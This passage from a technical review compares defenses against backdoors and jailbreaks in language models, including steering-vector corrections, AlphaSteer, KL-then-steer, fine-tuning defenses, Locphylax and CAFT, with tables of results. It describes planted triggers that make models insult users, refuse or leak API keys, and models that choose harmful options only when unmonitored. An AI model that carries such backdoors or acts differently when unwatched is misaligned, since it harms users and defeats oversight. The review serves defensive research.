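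A smaller test gives better evidence for a shared harmful part. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three behaviors and removed that average from a fourth vector, for sycophancy, without further training. This reduced the vector's increase in jailbreak success from 10.6 points to 4.7.

They also tried removing two, four or eight directions, which gave no clear benefit. Kim and colleagues found that protecting four refusal directions works better than protecting one, but the two results are compatible because removing several directions from a single vector always amounts to removing one, the vector's projection onto the space they span. A weight edit changes many different outputs, so extra directions can matter there.

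The correction did not repair other damage from steering. The uncorrected corrigibility vector lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 6.8 points, and the corrected one lowered it by 6.7. To adapt the method to a backdoor, a defender could measure the effect on triggered prompts and replace the false-refusal loss with the full KL divergence on clean prompts, including math problems.

### Steering that vanishes on clean activations

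Instead of adding a fixed vector, a steering map computes the change from the activation, $h' = h + \Delta h$, where $\Delta$ is a matrix. If the columns of $H$ are activations from sampled clean prompts, a null-space constraint requires

$$\Delta H = 0$$

so the map does nothing to any sampled activation, or to any weighted sum of them.

Suppose activations have three entries and the clean sample is (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Any activation whose third entry is zero is a weighted sum of these two, so $\Delta$ can respond only to the third entry. If the trigger adds (1, 0, 4), a suitable map is

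$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.25\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The triggered version of (1, 2, 0) is (2, 2, 4). The map adds (−1, 0, −4) to it, which restores (1, 2, 0), and adds nothing to either clean activation. But a clean prompt on a topic missing from the sample might have the activation (3, 1, 2). The map would change this to (2.5, 1, 0), setting the third entry to zero.

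*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) uses this constraint to make models refuse jailbreaks. It finds the directions in which clean activations are smallest, treats those as the null space, and uses ridge regression to fit a map from harmful activations to a refusal vector. The map has a closed-form solution, so it needs no gradient training. The table gives the share of jailbreaks blocked, then a utility score that averages two math tests, general helpfulness and compliance with harmless requests.

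| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0%, 67.1 | 100%, 29.1 | 91.9%, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6%, 77.6 | 100%, 19.7 | 97.3%, 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7%, 63.8 | 99.4%, 2.4 | 98.2%, 62.4 |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the protection with very little loss of performance on clean prompts. But when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared it with their own graded gate, the gate gave a better trade-off on all three models they tried. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had reported good results.

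Both small and large clean samples can cause problems. In a model with 2,560-entry activations, 1,000 clean activations leave at least 1,560 dimensions where the map can act, and a new clean prompt will usually have some component there. With many more samples than entries, the activations usually fill the whole space and leave no exact null space. AlphaSteer therefore has to treat small components as zero, so its effect on clean prompts is small but not zero. Zeng and colleagues found that many features in correct-label attacks are also active on clean prompts. A backdoor that works mainly through such features might leave too little signal for the map to use.

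### Training the model to tolerate the vector

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, change the model and leave the vector alone. Their method, KL-then-steer, adds randomly chosen steering vectors while fine-tuning the model on ordinary requests, and penalizes the KL divergence from the original, unsteered model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{new}}_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

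Some training batches have no steering, so that the model also keeps its normal behavior when the vector is off. After training, the defender steers the new model as usual.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, even though the training should in principle teach the model to ignore steering altogether. They attribute this result to jailbreak prompts being unlike the ordinary questions used in training. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with a vector that steers it toward refusal. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10 and the success rate of an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer.

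| Steering strength | Original: MT-Bench | Original: attack success | KL-then-steer: MT-Bench | KL-then-steer: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% | 6.63 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% | 6.43 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 | 74% |

At the medium strength, the training removed most of the loss in helpfulness, but steering barely reduced the attack. At the higher strength, steering reduced the attack more, but the trained model still lost well over a point in helpfulness. Its tolerance of steering extended to another purpose: it also gave more correct answers than the original when steered against agreeing with users' wrong suggestions. However, steering the original model only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt worked about as well as KL-then-steer without a classifier.

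The method could work less well on backdoors than on jailbreaks, which look very different from ordinary questions. A triggered prompt may be just an ordinary question with "Current year: 2024" in front of it. Training the model so that the vector doesn't change its answers to ordinary questions may therefore also stop the vector from working on triggered prompts, which would leave the backdoor active. Including triggered prompts in training, with the clean answers as targets, might prevent this, but that would be close to fine-tuning the backdoor away.

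In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later retrained much less of the model, replacing only the MLP at the steering layer and then fitting the vector to the modified model. On datasets of harmful requests not used in training, their method cut the attack success rate under steering from 42% to 14% in Gemma-3-4B and from 35% to 13% in Gemma-3-12B.

### Requirements, failures and tests on backdoors

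| Approach | What it needs | What it protects | Clean prompts unlike the sample | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized vector | Triggered and clean prompts, gradient training of one vector | Average outputs on the clean sample | Get the full vector, with no limit on the harm | Refusal |
| Li and Kasneci's correction | A finished vector, plus harmful, harmless and behavior prompts | Refusal of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones | Get the full corrected vector | Character traits, sycophancy, answer length |
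| Null-space map | Clean and target activations | Activations in the clean sample | Get steered according to how far they lie outside the sample | Refusal of jailbreaks |
| KL-then-steer | Fine-tuning on ordinary requests | Outputs on those requests while steering is on | May suffer the usual damage from steering | Jailbreaks, sycophancy |

No published study seems to have tested any of these four on a backdoored language model. The closest result is for a steering method called CDAS. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) reports that after training on red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke bad behavior, CDAS also worked on the true trigger. That would help a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but the result is about controlling the backdoor, not about side effects on clean prompts. Zhong and colleagues tested vectors on backdoored models, but they got those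 vectors by decomposing activations, not by training with a penalty for changing clean outputs.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used models that choose harmful options only when the prompt indicates that nobody is monitoring them, much like a backdoor triggered by a condition. A vector trained on a single prompt that mentioned monitoring could make the models choose harmful options on prompts of that kind. Very little data can therefore be enough to train a vector that controls a conditional behavior, but fitting a vector to one prompt does not protect clean outputs unless the defender adds that protection.

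## Fine-tuning as an alternative and as a repair

A defender can fine-tune a backdoored model instead of removing a direction from it, or remove the direction and then fine-tune to repair the damage. Someone who has to train a model on data they don't trust can also block suspicious directions during training, so that a backdoor is less likely to form.

### Four fine-tuning defenses

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defenses based on fine-tuning:

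- Clean fine-tuning trains the model on 100 ordinary prompts and answers from the Alpaca instruction set.
- Trigger-inserted fine-tuning uses the same 100 examples but adds the trigger to every prompt, which teaches the model to answer as though the trigger weren't there.
- CROW starts from the observation that a trigger makes activations change more abruptly from layer to layer. It trains on the 100 clean examples with a penalty that keeps the activations of neighboring layers pointing in similar directions.
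- BD-VAX trains six pairs of variants of the model, one clean and one with a made-up backdoor. It compares their weights to find the MLP units to suppress, and then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

The table gives averages over six backdoors per model. Capability loss is a relative percentage (negative values are gains). KL divergence is measured in nats per token on clean prompts and again excludes the API-key backdoors.

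| Defense | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: loss | Gemma: KL | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: loss | Qwen: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | 0.54 | 65.4% | −2.0% | 0.57 |
| Trigger-inserted | 29.4% | −0.7% | 0.50 | 29.6% | −1.9% | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | 0.64 | 63.3% | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | 0.73 | 27.8% | −3.9% | 0.69 |

None of the four matched NEEDLE's average ASR, but the averages in the table combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. Averaging over both models and both triggers for each kind of backdoor gives a clearer picture:

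| Defense | ASR, insult | ASR, refusal | ASR, API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 6.5% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Trigger-inserted | 0.3% | 0.5% | 87.8% |
| CROW | 3.1% | 53.0% | 46.3% |
| BD-VAX | 4.4% | 56.4% | 37.3% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the insults but had almost no effect on the refusal and API-key backdoors. Its examples contain no triggers, so nothing in the training directly discourages the backdoor. The insults may have been easier to remove because their training data was simpler. For the other two backdoors, Kim and colleagues had added examples of when not to give the target response, which probably tied the behavior more tightly to its trigger. Clean fine-tuning also made only about 60 training updates, compared with the 750 used to plant each refusal backdoor.

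Of the four, only trigger-inserted fine-tuning uses the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE. It suppressed the backdoor better than NEEDLE on insults and refusals, where NEEDLE left averages of 1.6% and 8.4%.

Trigger-inserted fine-tuning may have failed on the API-key backdoor because of its training data. That backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code, and the attacker had already trained the model to answer other triggered requests normally. Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into general Alpaca prompts, so the fine-tuning mostly reinforced what the model already did. For NEEDLE, they estimated the direction from coding prompts. Fine-tuning on coding prompts with the trigger inserted might have worked much better.

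Fine-tuning also weakened refusal more than NEEDLE did. Removing the refusal backdoors with fine-tuning raised harmful-response rates by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 points with NEEDLE. This makes sense because the training replaced refusals with answers and included no harmful requests that the model should still refuse. Adding such requests would be easy, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

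CROW is the clearest case of a defense that removes a backdoor by damaging the model. In Gemma, it raised the harmful-response rate by about 20 points on average. In the Gemma model with the year-triggered API-key backdoor, the instruction-following score dropped from 74% to 32%, while the MMLU score hardly changed (57.0% to 56.5%). In Qwen, CROW did less damage but left most of the refusal and API-key attacks working.

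### Why scores can rise while outputs drift

Three of the four defenses improved the average benchmark score, but they changed next-token probabilities far more than NEEDLE did. Both can happen because KL divergence measures distance from the backdoored model, which may not be very good.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.4. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56 nats. This is as large as the average drift from clean fine-tuning, even though the change is entirely an improvement.

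Clean fine-tuning and BD-VAX both probably repaired damage from the attacker's training in Qwen with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor. Before any defense, this model scored 49% on the ARC science questions, while the version with the refusal backdoor scored 58%. Clean fine-tuning raised the insult version's score to 57%, and BD-VAX raised it to 59%. Trigger-inserted fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen's two insult versions by 2.5 to 3.4 points, with a drift of 0.75 to 0.81 nats. In the two refusal versions, it changed the average score by less than a point, with a drift of 0.31 to 0.33 nats.

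Some of the drift is probably just a change of style. A model that learns to write like the Alpaca examples will choose different words even when the content is the same, and this raises the KL divergence.

A similar pattern appears in preference training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. For a backdoor triggered by "CalatheaOrnata", DPO raised the average reward on prompts without the trigger from 2.64 to 3.56. They also combined DPO with latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to the activations that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model to behave well despite them. The combination removed the backdoor more effectively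 but raised the reward on clean prompts only to 3.08.

Trigger-inserted fine-tuning can weaken particular skills even when the average benchmark score holds steady or improves. In the API-key models, it changed the average by at most 1.1 points, but the score on GSM8K, a test of school math, fell by about 8 points in Gemma and by 4 to 5 in Qwen. Gains on other tests offset the loss. KL divergence was only 0.05 to 0.07 nats because Kim and colleagues measured it on coding prompts for these backdoors, and the damage was on other kinds of prompts. In Gemma, the same training also raised the harmful-response rate by 12 to 13 points.

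### How fair the comparison is

Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE and also ran its competitors, so they had more reason to find good settings for their own method. They used one set of hyperparameters per defense and one random seed for the fine-tuning. They took steps to be fair, such as adapting the released code for CROW and BD-VAX and keeping CROW's recommended learning rate, which is five times the rate they used for clean fine-tuning. But settings that suit one model can be too strong for another, which seems likely here because CROW's results in Gemma and Qwen are so different.

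NEEDLE also had an advantage in the data. A hundred examples are plenty for estimating an average direction but very few for fine-tuning. NEEDLE used another 200 responses to harmful requests to protect refusal, and none of the fine-tuning defenses had anything comparable. But clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX work without the trigger, so a defender could use them when NEEDLE isn't an option.

An independent test suggests that CROW's side effects don't come only from how Kim and colleagues ran it. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write positively or negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and then applied CROW with its authors' code and settings. A judge model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

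When Das and colleagues planted the negative bias with ordinary fine-tuning, CROW effectively removed it, reducing the average score from 0.21 to 0.12. But it also cut MMLU accuracy from 43% to 32% (guessing would give 25%). Against a stronger attack, trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote under a hidden instruction to be negative, CROW lowered accuracy from 46% to 40% and didn't reduce the negativity. These backdoors respond to a topic rather than a fixed string, so they may be harder for any defense to remove.

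The fairest comparison for NEEDLE would probably be trigger-inserted fine-tuning that uses prompts matching the backdoor, includes some harmful requests paired with refusals, and penalizes drift from the original model on clean prompts. Work on jailbreaks by Sheshadri and colleagues gives the penalty some support, since penalizing KL divergence on ordinary conversations generally gave better results than mixing in ordinary fine-tuning. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence shows that NEEDLE changes models less than fine-tuning with lightly tuned settings does, but not that fine-tuning has to cause this much drift.

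### Fine-tuning after removing a direction

If removing a direction damages a model, further training on clean examples might restore what the model lost. None of the backdoor studies described so far tried this after directional ablation.

Clean fine-tuning may have little to repair after an edit as mild as NEEDLE, which reduced benchmark performance by less than 1% on average. Fine-tuning moved Gemma's next-token probabilities about 18 times as far as NEEDLE did. It can also weaken refusal. In Gemma with the API-key backdoors, it raised the harmful-response rate from 23% to between 35% and 38%, and left at least 95% of the attacks working. Using the same training as a repair might therefore lose more safety than NEEDLE had preserved by protecting refusal. Repair makes more sense after a cruder edit, such as one that includes the early layers.

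The repair could also undo the removal, a risk that Kim and colleagues left untested. Weight orthogonalization leaves a matrix $W'$ with $b^\top W' = 0$, so the matrix can't write along the backdoor direction $b$. Let $z$ be the matrix's input for some token and $\delta$ the gradient of the training loss with respect to its output. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W'' = W' - \eta\,\delta z^\top, \qquad b^\top W'' = -\eta\,(b^\top\delta)\,z^\top$$

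The matrix can therefore write along $b$ again whenever this would lower the loss, that is, whenever $b^\top\delta \neq 0$. On clean examples this restores the direction's ordinary uses, which is the purpose of the repair. But the edit may have left other parts of the backdoor in place, such as the early layers that detect the trigger and any later units that respond to $b$. Restoring a fairly small component along $b$ might reconnect them.

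The defender can keep the repair from restoring a component along $b$ by leaving runtime projection on during training. If the model projects out $b$ just after the matrix writes to the residual stream, the component along $b$ no longer affects the loss, so $b^\top\delta = 0$ and a plain gradient step leaves $b^\top W'' = 0$. Common optimizers such as Adam can reintroduce a slight component because they rescale each entry of the gradient separately. With $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, a gradient of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along $b$, but Adam's first step would follow roughly (1, −1), whose component is −0.2. The defender can remove this component by orthogonalizing the weights again after training. The model would then have to recover its skills through other directions, and it may not recover every skill.

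### Locphylax: planting backdoors and training them away

The best-documented recovery training belongs to a defense that doesn't remove a direction. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Locphylax, which works without knowing the original trigger and has two stages:

1. The defender plants two new backdoors with known triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both produce the same harmless response, "What can I say". An extra loss term pulls the last-layer activations for the two triggers together.
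2. The defender trains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the planted triggers, along with ordinary clean examples.

After the first stage, the attacker's trigger often produces "What can I say" as well, because its last-layer activations have moved close to those of the new triggers. The method depends on this side effect, which lets the second stage correct all three triggers together. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested the same basic idea in the Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier.

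Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax mainly on movie-review classifiers made from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor added "Aha" before the answer, and the trigger was a word, a phrase or a passage of Shakespeare. The table gives averages over the three triggers.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
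|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 2.9% | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 4.4% | 89.6% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The average attack success rate afterwards was 4.41%. Clean accuracy did not fall by more than half a percentage point in any of the nine cases, and the average MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 63.7%. Clean fine-tuning alone was unreliable here, as it was for Kim and colleagues.

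Both tests of clean behavior use very short answers, so they provide little evidence about writing, math or refusal. The "Aha" backdoor is also unusually mild. When Lin and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger for a backdoor that produces harmful answers, the attack success rate after the defense was 23%.

In their analysis of the Qwen model's attention heads, the layer whose heads mattered most for the attacker's trigger was layer 18 before the first stage and layer 4 after it. Disrupting a single head in layer 4 then cut the trigger's success by about 94% on average, compared with about 40% for layer 18 beforehand. A backdoor direction estimated before fine-tuning could easily miss the backdoor afterwards, so a defender who combines the two methods should estimate it again.

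### Blocking directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is for a different situation, in which the defender runs the fine-tuning but can't be sure the data is clean. The defender chooses some directions in advance and projects them out of the activations throughout training. If the columns of $Q$ are at right angles, have length one and span those directions, the projection is

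$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The model has to fit the data without using these directions, so training is less likely to produce a backdoor that depends on them. After training, the defender turns the projection off, so no edit directly harms performance on clean prompts, but the model may have learned less from the data or learned it differently.

Mahmoud and colleagues used CAFT with the sparse-autoencoder features that several of their backdoors share. They trained models on the same poisoned data with and without it. In Qwen3-8B the results were:

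| Backdoor | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, CAFT | Used to choose the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| Fixed message, "We are watching you" | 100% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 89.0% | 2.0% | No |
| Wrong sentiment label | 100% | 8.6% | No |

The last two rows are the better test, because a real defender wouldn't have examples of the attacker's backdoor when choosing the features. The defender still needs a suitable autoencoder for the model and other backdoors to learn from.

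CAFT was much less useful in some other cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor worked 32% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 29% after CAFT. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent. CAFT can't stop poisoned data from teaching the backdoor through directions outside the blocked set.

Mahmoud and colleagues lowered the learning rate for CAFT on the Gemma models to 0.00002, a tenth of their usual rate, to keep training stable. They don't make clear whether the ordinary fine-tuning in the comparison used the lower rate as well. If it didn't, weaker training could also explain some of the reduction in ASR.

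For clean performance, they report only MMLU, averaged over five backdoors:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 24.7% |

CAFT scores slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning in most rows, but its gains in both Gemma models come from one backdoor, the fixed message. Ordinary fine-tuning on that backdoor cut Gemma-3-4B's score to 38.4%, compared with 52.8% for CAFT. On the other four backdoors, CAFT averaged about 1.4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning in that model.

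The two larger Qwen models scored at chance with both kinds of training. Either the fine-tuning had ruined them or the test scored their answers incorrectly, and either way the scores can't show whether CAFT did any harm. Qwen3-8B, which had the strongest suppression results, is missing from the comparison. There are also no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the table can't show how much either kind of training lowered performance.

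A more direct test would be to fine-tune on data known to be clean, with and without CAFT, and compare how well the model learns the intended task. For example, blocking features that are also involved in ordinary refusal could make safety training less effective.
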